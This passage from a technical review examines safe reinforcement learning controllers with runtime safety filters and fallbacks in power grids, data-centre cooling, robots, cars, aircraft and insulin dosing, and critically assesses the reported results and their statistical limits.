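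The controller has two levels. A learned policy chooses to do nothing or to disconnect one line, which can relieve an overload elsewhere. A shield then simulates the proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if a line would exceed its limit or part of the grid would be cut off. Malik writes in one passage that the shield replaces a rejected action with the closest safe one, and in another that it does nothing instead.

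Malik trained the policies with PPO on a small 14-node grid and tested them with a forced line outage. The table gives averages over 20 episodes of at most 200 steps.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Shield interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Ordinary PPO policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

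The shield made the ordinary policy last three times as long, but peak loading still averaged 1.14, above the limit. This may be because an outage can overload a line before the controller acts. If the shield then replaces a rejected action with doing nothing, the line stays overloaded. Another weakness is that the shield looks only one step ahead. In a test without outages, random actions filtered by the shield kept the grid running for an average of only 102 steps, although peak loading averaged 0.96. The grid probably often failed for reasons that the one-step check had missed.

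The two-level policy clearly did best, and its results were mostly due to the policy itself, since the shield intervened on average only once every four episodes. It isn't clear what the policy did well, because Malik did not compare it with taking no action, and a policy that rarely acts would also need few interventions. Twenty episodes without a collapse are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

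Malik then moved the policies to a much larger grid without retraining. This test shows almost no benefit from the added safety. Malik reports strong generalisation because the full system survived all 200 steps, but every other version did too. Average peak loading was 0.87 for the full system, 0.88 for the ordinary policy without a shield, and 0.98 for the two-level policy without a shield.

The numbers are best treated as provisional because the shield's threshold is 1.0 in one part of the paper and 0.98 in another, and the paper still contains a drafting note about replacing the figures.

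### Handing unfamiliar conditions to an optimiser

The controller in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* hands over to an optimiser when its neural networks disagree too much about an action. The main test uses a simulated low-voltage network with 907 nodes, 102 controllable generators, 51 solar installations and 13 batteries. The learner chooses 286 settings for each hour of the day.

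The method treats device limits as hard and voltage and line limits as soft, handling the soft limits with a Lagrange multiplier. The learner had a higher final reward and a lower long-term cost than all the comparison methods, including PPO, TD3 and a variant of CPO. But a reference model predictive controller had no violations and an average reward of −16.53, while the learner, with one choice of penalty weights, had a reward of −17.58 and small violations. On a network that engineers can model this well, the learner's main advantage is speed, since it produces an action without solving an optimisation problem.

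In operation, disagreement among the learner's networks triggers a handover. During training, the learner instead receives a bonus for trying actions on which the networks disagree. This helps it explore the grid's behaviour quickly, but it is the opposite of cautious exploration and should be done in a simulator.

The study set the handover threshold on simulated days with load surges, solar dropouts or price spikes. A state counted as critical if the learner fell short of a reference policy by more than three times the acceptable amount. The final tests used other days, some based on household consumption from London smart meters and on measured sunlight. At the 10% tolerance for missed dangers, the handovers removed 90.7% of the lost reward in critical states, in addition to the excess cost reported earlier. The optimiser took over in about three quarters of the episodes, so it accounts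 for much of this improvement.

The optimiser can do this only because it has a full model of the network. It also needs correct measurements, so falsified sensor readings that trigger the handover can mislead the optimiser too.

The table compares what the three approaches need to know and what they leave out.

| Check or fallback | Model required | Measurements required | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
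| Multi-energy check | Heat output for each setting | Heat demand and operating conditions | Voltages and line loading |
| Grid2Op shield | A simulator with the current layout and line ratings | Loads, generation and line status | Voltages, and overloads that develop after one step |
| Network optimiser | Layout, electrical properties of the lines, and device limits | Loads, solar output and battery charge | Later periods |

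### Tests on real equipment

All three of these studies are simulations. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, sets out a sequence of steps from simulation to live control:

1. Train the policy and develop its safety checks in a simulator.
2. Test it with *hardware in the loop*, which means connecting real control hardware to a simulated plant.
3. Run it in *shadow mode* at a real site, where it receives live measurements but its actions are only logged.
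4. Give it control in stages.

This is a plan rather than a result, but it illustrates what each kind of test can establish. Hardware in the loop can reveal delays and communication faults that a pure simulation misses. Shadow mode shows what the learner would have done on real data, but not how the plant would have responded, because the conventional controller was running the plant throughout.

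*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a controller that Google put into live operation in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible actions will affect temperature and energy use. The controller discards low-confidence actions and checks the rest against the operators' limits. The local control system then checks the chosen action again. If the plant violates a limit anyway, it switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also return to the conventional rules at any time, and the transfer is gradual to prevent abrupt changes.

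Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months, even though they deliberately restricted the controller to a narrow operating range. These are the company's own figures, measured against the plants' past performance, so other changes may have contributed. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that an earlier Google claim, a 40% saving from a system that only advised operators, was criticized because it lacked peer review and reproducibility.

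Sources also disagree about whether Google's controller counts as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves it out because no public primary source rules out ordinary predictive control. But *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), a paper from DeepMind, Google and the building company Trane, describes its learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. The label matters less for safety than the procedure, in which a learned model predicts the result of each possible action and the controller rejects risky actions.

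Luo and colleagues provide much stronger evidence because they compared their learner with a conventional controller over the same period. The two controllers alternated daily for three months at each of two cooling plants, one at a university and one at a mixed commercial building. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learner used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It saved less in hot weather and at high demand, possibly because equipment running near full capacity leaves little to optimise.

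The learner had 59 limits on its actions, which it must never break, and 24 limits on later measurements, where small violations were acceptable. At each step it drew 100,000 permitted actions and predicted their effects with an ensemble of networks. An action stayed in consideration only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average forecast of the measurement, σ the disagreement among the networks, α a caution factor and u the limit. Suppose the water must stay below 8 °C and α is 2. A forecast of 7.5 °C passes if σ is 0.1 °C, but fails if σ is 0.4 °C, because the cautious estimate is then 8.3 °C. If no safe action remained, control returned to the conventional rules.

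The live tests exposed problems that simulations tend to miss. Some combinations of action limits left no permitted action, so the engineers had to work out with the building managers which limits were necessary. Some of the measurement limits were so tight that even the conventional controller violated them. The historical records were also of limited use, because the conventional controller had varied many settings so little that the predictions of networks trained on its data often didn't depend on those settings at all. Luo and colleagues detected this by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as expected.

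There are more recent results from live systems, but the details that matter for safety are harder to find. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 test in which a policy trained on stored data saved 14–21% of energy in a working data centre. The 2024 power-systems review describes DeepThermal, which learned from one to two years of stored data and then adjusted combustion in four Chinese coal-fired power stations. In tests of 1 to 1.5 hours, too short to reveal much about rare failures, it raised combustion efficiency by at most 0.52%.

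The review counts every real deployment as safe reinforcement learning, on the grounds that any method used in practice must avoid violations. This assumes that deployed methods are safe, which should be tested. The review concludes more cautiously that applications so far have been in low-risk, small-scale systems. Cooling is a good place to start because temperatures change slowly and a conventional controller can take over. But good results in a cooling plant are weak evidence that a method would be safe on a grid, where a failure can spread within seconds. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that studies of prediction models for data centres rarely measure how much energy the better predictions save.

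### What transfers badly

A policy trained on one grid layout may learn that disconnecting a particular line relieves its neighbour. After a fault elsewhere, the same action can overload the neighbour. The 2024 review notes that fixed or precomputed safety rules also need frequent revision, because grids change as operators switch lines and equipment ages. A shield that simulates each action adapts automatically, but only if its model is up to date. If one of two parallel lines has failed and the model still shows both in service, the shield may calculate a loading of 60% for the remaining line when the actual loading is 120%.

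Missing measurements cause similar errors. Malik's controller receives the complete state of the grid, but many real distribution networks have few sensors. Suppose the voltage is 1.00 at the transformer, 0.97 at a sensor halfway along a cable and 0.94 at the far end. The last customers are below the permitted band, but a controller that uses only the sensor reading records no violation and receives no penalty, so more training won't correct the mistake.

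Even existing sensors can mislead a learner. In the cooling tests, temperature sensors drifted over time, and their readings jumped when engineers recalibrated them. The learner adapted to some of the miscalibration, which helped until recalibration made its adjustment wrong. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs could respond to such a jump even though the plant has not changed.

Several learning controllers on one network can also jointly exceed a limit that each stays within on its own. Suppose a transformer has 0.6 MW of spare capacity and two battery controllers each propose charging at 0.5 MW. Each battery's filter simulates only its own battery's action and allows it because the transformer has enough capacity. Together, the batteries overload the transformer by 0.4 MW. If both controllers then stop charging, the capacity is free again and the cycle repeats.

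Giving each battery a fixed share of 0.3 MW prevents the overload but wastes half the spare capacity whenever one battery is idle. A central check can allocate the capacity more efficiently, but it needs measurements from both batteries and a safe default for when communication fails. Malik describes control by several learners as an open problem, particularly when each has different information.

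## Results on cars, mobile robots and aircraft

Unlike two batteries that share a transformer, a car and the drivers around it have no central check to coordinate them. The car's controller has to assume how the other drivers will behave, and because the car covers 10 m per step, there is little time to correct a wrong assumption. The car's sensors may also detect a pedestrian late or measure a distance incorrectly.

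The safe end state depends on the vehicle. A car or a ground robot can usually stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its baseline policy may be a level turn away from the danger. The radius of such a turn is

R = V²/(g · tan φ)

where V is the speed, φ the bank angle and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 m/s and a bank of 60°, the radius is about 2.4 km. An aircraft flying straight at a closed airspace therefore has to start turning at least 2.4 km before the boundary, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn. A steeper bank shortens this distance but raises the load on the pilot, which is 1/cos φ. It is 2 g at 60° and almost 4 g at 75°, so a limit on the load also determines how late the aircraft can turn.

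### Learned controllers on a pendulum and a rover

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two complete Simplex systems. In both, the learned controller and the safety functions share one chip but run in separate virtual machines, so a crash or cyberattack that affects the learned controller should not reach the monitor.

One system uses a neural network trained in simulation to balance a pole on a rotating arm. A monitor calculates an instability index, which is 0 at the balance point and 1 at the edge of the region from which a linear controller can recover the pole. The monitor switches to the linear controller when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network when it falls to 0.1. When the researchers pushed the pole, the network drove it towards instability, and the linear controller brought it back.

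The monitor checks only the current state, so a single bad action could carry the pole out of the region before the switch. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this but say it never happened in their experiments. The timing was also tight, with the network's slowest measured response taking 3.976 ms of the 4 ms available. The monitor checks for missed deadlines, so a slightly slower network should cause more handovers to the linear controller rather than more falls.

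The other system drives a small rover through a 20 m corridor with two turns. Its neural network learned the task by reinforcement learning in a simulator and needed no further training on the rover. A laser scanner measures the distance ahead and at 45° to either side ten times a second. As an obstacle gets closer, the monitor limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stops the rover until a person releases it.

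The researchers tried three dangerous situations:

- They commanded nearly the rover's top speed of 3 m/s towards a wall, and the rover stopped in time.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor ordered a stop within 100 ms.
- They simulated a cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover still finished the course, with the monitor reducing its speed in places.

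These are individual runs, so they show that the mechanism works but don't give a collision rate. The protection at the sides also depends partly on the learned network. Nesti and colleagues kept the side zones small to avoid needless stops in a corridor about two metres wide. They argue that this is safe because the network cannot command more than 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that restriction. The rover then swung from side to side and came close enough to the walls to trigger the speed limits.

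### How far ahead a monitor has to look

In a harder test, Jäger and colleagues injected faults while their robot had to stay within 1 m of its path. Their 2026 method chooses among several verified controllers, and here they used two versions of a path-following controller. One aims for 1 m/s and can recover from a wider range of states, while the other aims for 1.5 m/s and recovers faster on average.

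The first simulations used the same equations as the safety proof. In each run, the unverified controller's steering commands were reversed for three seconds. Predicting one control step ahead, or 0.05 s, was enough to keep the robot within 0.99 m of its path in all 4,000 runs.

The same prediction failed badly on the physical robot and in a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and noisy sensors. The table shows the largest deviation from the path for different prediction times.

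| Prediction time | Realistic simulator | Robot, slower controller | Robot, faster controller | Robot, both controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The controllers and their certified regions were the same in every row. The robot stayed within its limit only because the researchers found a long enough prediction time by experiment, so the proof alone does not cover the physical robot. With a prediction time of 0.75 s, the robot completed 70 interventions without a violation. Even if the interventions were independent, up to 4% could still fail. Jäger and colleagues suggest adding wheel slip and actuator delays to the equations, which could replace tuning the prediction time by experiment.

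Having two verified controllers helped only slightly. In the first simulations, the unverified controller kept control until the robot was 0.44 m from the path on average, compared with 0.41 m when only the slower verified controller was available. On the physical robot, the pair was the only arrangement that broke the limit at 0.5 s. The violations occurred when the system switched directly to the faster controller during a recovery.

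Finally, the researchers replaced the faulty controller with a neural network trained to imitate a person driving the robot. With a prediction time of 0.6 s, the robot strayed at most 0.41 m from its path in three runs on an urban test track. The verified controllers took over about once per run, for roughly a second, not counting handovers at the start and finish. The network therefore did most of the driving, whereas in the group's 2025 tests the baseline policy was in control so often that the learner added almost no speed. Because imitation involves no trial and error, these runs test the monitor but not safe exploration.

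### Simulated road driving

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, add corrections to an existing driving network without changing the network. Their method first estimates the states from which the original network would keep the car safe indefinitely. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a correction that returns the car to one of these states as quickly as possible.

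Such a correction could prevent the collision with an obstacle 60 m ahead that occurs because the policy never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s². The correction brakes at 5 m/s² until the car is 40 m from the obstacle and has slowed to about 14 m/s. The policy's gentler braking is then enough to stop the car in time, and the correction switches off.

Guan and Li tested this on 1,708 simulated scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded urban driving. A scenario counted as unsafe if the car collided or left the drivable area. The table also includes a version of the original network that they retrained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The totals are calculated from their counts and percentages.

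| Policy | Unsafe scenarios repaired | Safe scenarios made unsafe | Unsafe scenarios in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 244 (14%) |
| With corrections | 117 | 13 | 140 (8%) |
| Retrained | 111 | 593 | 726 (43%) |

Guan and Li report a 48% reduction in safety incidents, but that figure counts only the repaired scenarios. The reduction is 43% when the 13 new failures are included. Retraining repaired almost as many scenarios but tripled the total number of failures. The retraining used only scenarios in which the original policy had failed, which may be why the network lost much of its ability to handle the others.

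In the scenarios that were already safe, the correction was active 1.2% of the time, and average scores for comfort, efficiency and other driving qualities changed by less than half a point out of 100. In the unsafe scenarios, it was active 39% of the time. It intervened in about 202 of these 244, so at least 85 ended badly despite an intervention.

The accompanying guarantee covers only disturbances from which the car can still recover, and it assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state. In operation, neural networks estimate whether recovery is possible, and their estimates can be wrong.

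Added safety measures can also reduce task performance or leave problems unsolved. *PlanRL* (2026) reports that adding a rule to a learned planner in a driving simulator improved its infraction score from 81 to 87 out of 100, but route completion fell from 99% to 93%. The success rate rose only from 67% to 70%.

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lets an expert take over during training when the estimated risk is high. In simulated tests with adversarial traffic, its collision rate was 70% lower than with the standard algorithm SAC. Such a reduction can still leave a high risk. For example, a 20% collision rate would fall to 6%. The study also includes tests with static and moving obstacles on a physical ground robot, but none of the driving results comes from a car on a test track or public road.

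### Assumptions about other drivers

In one of Guan and Li's scenarios, a vehicle pulls out from the side while the car is slowing for a red light. The original policy brakes and collides, while the corrected policy speeds up from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s and passes with a gap of 0.53 m. But the other vehicle follows a recorded path and can't react. If a real driver moved towards the car 1 m/s faster than in the recording, that gap would close in about half a second.

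*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) makes the stronger assumption that all vehicles cooperate. Each vehicle broadcasts its state and route. Before each action, a safety filter simulates every vehicle braking to a standstill along its route and limits how quickly the smallest clearance in that simulation may shrink. Braking to a standstill remains possible after every permitted action, so the filter always finds a safe action at the next step.

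In simulations based on recordings of 1,264 human-driven vehicles at a roundabout, the filtered policies had no collisions, and their median travel time was 14% shorter than the human drivers'. Some of that gain may come from the shared information, which the human drivers did not have. The vehicles covered only 115 km in total, or about 91 m each, so the simulations alone are compatible with a rate of up to 2.6 collisions per 100 km. The proof gives much stronger assurance, but only if the vehicles move as modelled, every vehicle cooperates and no message is late.

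The next table shows what can happen when such an assumption is wrong. Two cars drive at 20 m/s, and the rear one can brake at 5 m/s². The last column gives the difference in speed at impact if the rear car keeps a gap of only 5 m.

| What the front car does | Gap needed | Impact speed with a 5 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 5 m/s², and the rear car reacts at once | 0 m | No collision |
| Brakes at 5 m/s², and the rear car reacts 0.5 s late | 10 m | 2.5 m/s |
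| Brakes at 8 m/s², and the rear car reacts at once | 15 m | 5.5 m/s |
| Brakes at 8 m/s², and the rear car reacts 0.5 s late | 25 m | 6.3 m/s |
| Stops dead in a crash, and the rear car reacts at once | 40 m | 18.7 m/s |

Under the assumptions in the first row, a designer can correctly prove that a 5 m gap is safe, but a late message or a human driver who brakes harder than assumed is enough to cause a collision. The assumptions in the last row avoid this but require a gap so large that other drivers will constantly fill it on a busy road.

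In its tests, *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) varies how closely other drivers prefer to follow, how often they speed and how likely they are to behave adversarially. It measures the share of episodes without a collision separately for training and deployment.

The fallback can also be a weak point. In the highway-merging experiments of *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the fallback is the available action with the lowest predicted proximity risk. If every available action is dangerous, the fallback is dangerous too.

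### Flight tests

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report what they believe is the first use of a control barrier function on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Their system, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180° turn. The weight of the backup manoeuvre is

λ = e^(−βh)

where h is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if it began the manoeuvre now, and β is a constant. The weight rises to 1 as the margin shrinks to zero, so the backup manoeuvre has full control at the edge of the safe set. In RL-AR, by contrast, a trained network chooses the weight, and nothing forces it to reach 1 in time.

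For the car, h is the spare distance. If β is 0.1 per metre, the backup manoeuvre is full braking and the request is to accelerate at 2 m/s², the car would brake at 0.1 m/s² when it is at 52 m and travelling at 20 m/s. At 44 m and the same speed, it would brake at 2.7 m/s², slightly less than the 2.9 m/s² it needs to stay in its safe set over a half-second step. The proof assumes continuous control, so this kind of mixing requires frequent updates.

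The flights took place in September 2024 on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break its limits: an altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, a virtual fence, and a load between 0.2 and 4 g. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes. The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and did not cross the fence, but the measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, which is a violation by the strict definition of a hard limit. Guardrails had restricted only the commanded load, and the real aircraft overshot the command in a way that the simplified model did not predict.

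The aircraft also bounced slightly near its altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup manoeuvre. Giving the pilot less influence there would have reduced the bouncing, but the designers wanted to preserve the pilot's authority. The pilot could override Guardrails, and did so to end one test.

AI agents had already flown the X-62A on 12 test flights against simulated opponents in December 2022, according to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory. DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency, reports that a safety pilot was on board to take control if necessary and that the flights differed in some ways from the simulations.

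Later tests used a crewed F-16 as the opponent. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the tests built up gradually from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose encounters, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from meeting, which leaves a safety pilot little time to notice a fault and react.

FlightGlobal reports that a safety pilot is always on board during autonomous flights. The U.S. Air Force article *SECAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* reports that on one flight in May 2024, neither the safety pilot nor the passenger, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall, touched the controls. This is encouraging, but one flight provides almost no evidence of how often a safety pilot would need to take over. The 21 flights of the dogfighting programme also can't be counted as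 21 tests of one controller, because the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of those flights.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A does not include real-world sensors or non-cooperative opponents. Both also make road driving difficult.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* presents its system as suitable for AI pilots too, but its flight tests used only a human pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined run-time assurance with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, using a detailed model of the X-62A. In a simulated test, the network held the aircraft on a course towards another aircraft, and the safety system had to steer it away.

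## Results in insulin dosing and other clinical control

An F-16 responds to a command within seconds, but insulin delivered under the skin takes about an hour to reach its peak effect. A controller that chooses a dose every five minutes therefore makes about a dozen decisions before the first dose peaks.

People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An *artificial pancreas* supplies it using a pump, a sensor that measures glucose every few minutes, and a control algorithm. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL. If glucose is high after a meal and the controller gives 0.5 units at each of twelve steps, it has delivered 6 units by the time the first dose's effect peaks, enough to lower even a very high level of 300 mg/dL to 60. The simulated testbed in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement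 Learning* (2026) prevents doses from stacking up this way. After each *bolus*, a dose given all at once, it blocks another for 60 minutes.

An insulin pump can lower glucose but not raise it, and stopping the pump does not remove the insulin already delivered. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) note in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* that most cases of low glucose improve only when the patient eats carbohydrates. Stopping insulin is also only a temporary fallback, because a patient who goes without it for too long can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

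### Low glucose and the target range

The usual target range for blood glucose is 70 to 180 mg/dL. Low glucose is the more urgent danger because it can quickly cause confusion, seizures and loss of consciousness. A severe low can be fatal within six hours, according to *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026). High glucose does most of its damage over years, although a complete lack of insulin is also an emergency.

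Time in the target glucose range can therefore be a soft limit. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, cite clinical goals of at least 70% of the time in range and less than 4% below it. These goals allow mild lows for up to about 58 minutes a day. A designer could set the hard limit at 54 mg/dL, the threshold for a severe low.

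A reward alone does not enforce this ranking. Zhao and colleagues give each reading a reward between 0 and 1, with 1 at the ideal level and 0 below 50 mg/dL. A reading of 250 mg/dL earns about 0.4 under their formula. Two such readings reduce the total reward more than one reading below 50 mg/dL, although the low reading is far more dangerous. Their controller therefore also has a separate module that corrects doses.

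### Unannounced meals and differences between patients

In standard *basal–bolus* dosing, the patient receives a steady supply of basal insulin and a bolus for each meal. Huang and colleagues calculate the bolus from the patient's total daily insulin, D. One unit covers 500/D grams of carbohydrate and lowers glucose by 1,800/D mg/dL. When D is 45 units, one unit covers 11 g and lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, so a 60 g meal requires 5.4 units. If the patient eats only half the meal, the extra 2.7 units lower glucose by 108 mg/dL, for example from 140 to 32.

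A fully automatic controller avoids such errors because users do not have to enter their meals. But it can respond only once glucose is rising, and its insulin then takes another hour to peak. Zhang and colleagues tested this with an unannounced meal of 90 g. Peak glucose rose from 221 to 324 mg/dL, and time in range fell from 77.6% to 63.8%. Time below range also rose, from 3.8% to 6.9%, probably because the late insulin was still working after the body had absorbed the meal. The review *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes one way to respond sooner, in which a detector recognises a meal from the glucose readings and a reinforcement learner then chooses the bolus.

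The same dose can also be harmless for one patient and dangerous for another. By the formula, each unit lowers blood glucose by 90 mg/dL in a child who needs 20 units a day, more than twice as much as in the patient above. Both Zhao et al. and Huang et al. therefore train a separate policy for each virtual patient.

### What the simulator studies found

Most researchers in this field use the UVA/Padova simulator, which includes 30 virtual adults, adolescents and children. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it as a replacement for animal tests of new type 1 diabetes treatments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020), an influential early study, used the SAC algorithm to train a controller that needed no meal announcements. Huang and colleagues report that the controller nearly halved the median glucose risk and reduced total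 time with low glucose by 99.8%, based on 2.1 million simulated hours (about 240 years) of data. They add that this and similar controllers were not designed with safety in mind.

More recent controllers limit or check each dose. The table gives medians for the first row and averages for the others.

| Study | Virtual patients | Controller | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL | Comparison: time in range / below |
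|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 30 | PPO with dose correction | 87.45% | 0.75% | PID with announced meals: 76.53% / 2.87% |
| Huang and colleagues | 10 adults | PPO with forecast check | 72.51% | 1.62% | Basal–bolus: 69.85% / 0.95% |
| Huang and colleagues | 10 children | PPO with forecast check | 55.21% | 3.21% | Basal–bolus: 66.47% / 7.95% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 adults and adolescents | MPC with a learned model and dose limits | 77.6% | 3.8% | PID: 70.2% / 5.6%; safe reinforcement learning: 74.9% / 4.8% |

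The table does not rank the three controllers, because the tests differed. For example, the virtual adults ate 290 to 400 g of carbohydrate a day in the first study and 180 g in the second.

#### Correcting the dose from the last two readings

The module that Zhao and colleagues use multiplies the learner's dose by

(g/112.5) · (g/g_prev)²

where g is the current glucose reading and g_prev the one before. It also reduces doses at night and stops insulin below 80 mg/dL. If glucose has fallen from 105 to 100 mg/dL, the patient gets 81% of the requested dose. If it has risen from 195 to 200, the patient gets 187%. A module meant to make dosing safer can therefore nearly double a dose, and its formula ignores insulin still active from earlier doses.

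This caused no severe lows in the tests, where the largest dose the learner chose was 0.52 units. But the tests covered only ten days for each of 30 patients. Even if those 300 days were independent, the results would be compatible with a severe low on one day in a hundred.

In one virtual adolescent, insulin peaked about half an hour before breakfast, probably because the learner had learned when the patient usually eats. Dosing early helps to offset the delay before insulin acts, but it is risky if the patient then skips breakfast. The simulated meals varied only by up to 30 minutes in timing and 20% in size, so a missed meal would be a new situation for the policy.

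#### Forecasting before each dose

Huang and colleagues object that such a correction reacts to the current reading and cannot prevent a low. Their controller uses a neural network to forecast glucose over the next 30 minutes for 30 possible dose sequences. It discards sequences predicted to cause a severe low and chooses the best remaining one. If it discards them all, it falls back on the same correction formula.

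The forecast is too short for the same reason that the five-step forecast was too short for the car. Insulin peaks after about an hour, so a dose can pass a 30-minute check and still cause severely low blood glucose later, when the pump cannot remove the insulin. The check also starts only once the network's typical forecast error has dropped below 15 mg/dL, so a policy with little training doses the virtual patient unchecked until then. RL-AR avoids relying on such a policy in its simulated glucose tasks by initially giving almost all the weight to a standard controller.

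In adults, the forecast check slightly increased time in range compared with standard dosing, but also time below range. The percentages reported for standard dosing add up to 103%, so small differences may not mean much. In children, Huang and colleagues consider standard dosing clearly better because it gave more time in range and far less time above 250 mg/dL (4.6% compared with 15.8%). However, children spent an average of 28 minutes a day below 54 mg/dL with standard dosing, compared with about 3 minutes with the learned controller. A designer who treats severe lows as a hard limit could reasonably prefer the learned controller, although both controllers broke that limit.

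#### Capping the dose

Zhang and colleagues tested a controller that plans insulin doses with MPC and a learned model. A limiter caps each five-minute dose at 3 units and the change from one dose to the next at 0.75 units. In the run they analysed, the limiter changed every proposed dose, by an average of 1.7 units. They acknowledge that keeping doses within these limits does not guarantee safe glucose levels.

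For example, the limits permit doses of 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3 units in four consecutive steps, and the total of 7.5 units would lower glucose by 300 mg/dL in the patient described earlier. As written, the second limit also applies to reductions, so a controller that has just delivered 3 units and needs to stop must first deliver another 4.5 units. A cap on the total insulin still active in the body would be more useful, and the controller should always be free to reduce a dose to zero.

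Adapting the limits to each patient's insulin sensitivity reduced time below range from 3.8% to 3.2% and the share of altered doses from 100% to 72%.

Some patients were also at much higher risk than the average. In the main results, the 20% of patients with the most time below range spent 11% of their time there, or 2.6 hours a day. (A later comparison in the same paper gives 7.3%.) When a reinforcement learner suggested doses to the planner, this group's time below range fell from 11% to 6.7%, while the average over all patients rose from 3.8% to 4.0%. Patients spent less time below range with the main controller than with the safe reinforcement learning method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

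#### Years of practice for each patient

None of these results shows that a controller could learn safely on a patient from the start. Zhao and colleagues needed more than 4,000 simulated days, over a decade in real life, to train a good policy for one patient. They acknowledge that the frequent treatment failures during that time would be intolerable. Huang and colleagues trained for 400,000 five-minute steps, or almost four years, per patient.

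### Learning from patients' records

Researchers can let a learner experiment on patients if its mistakes do little harm. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* describes the REINFORCE trial, in which the learner chose text messages encouraging people with diabetes to take their medication. A badly chosen insulin dose can kill, so researchers usually start from stored records when the learner is to choose drug doses. An early example is *A Reinforcement Learning–Based Method for Management of Type 1 Diabetes* (Oroojeni Mohammad Javad, Agboola and colleagues, 2019), which developed dose recommendations from clinical data.

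Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. People with type 2 diabetes still produce some insulin but respond to it poorly, and some need injections. The researchers trained a model to predict how a patient's glucose would respond to treatment. They then trained a policy by trial and error on this model, and also rewarded it for staying close to clinicians' doses. The model's predictions were off by 38 mg/dL on average, so a patient with a forecast of 100 mg/dL could easily be below 70.

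A new policy is hard to evaluate from patient records because few patients received the treatment it recommends. For example, if a policy agrees with clinicians on 80% of doses, independently each time, and patients receive three doses a day, it agrees on all 21 doses in a week for only 0.9% of patients, or about 120 out of 13,000. In *Optimizing Health Coaching for Patients With Type 2 Diabetes Using Machine Learning*, the learned policy matched the coach's choice for 31 of 177 patients at the first stage and 25 at the second, so at most 25 patients received the recommended coaching at both stages.

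Importance sampling cannot estimate the effects of doses that clinicians never gave, so a policy that recommends unusually high doses may look excellent only because the records contain no patients harmed by them.

Records also often omit the reasons for a decision. A clinician may reduce a dose because the patient will be fasting before surgery, and a learner without this information can misestimate the effect of the lower dose. Wang and colleagues found that patients tended to have better glucose control when their actual doses were close to those the policy recommended. This may be because the recommendations were good, or because patients with stable glucose are easier to treat and clinicians and the policy agree more often on their doses.

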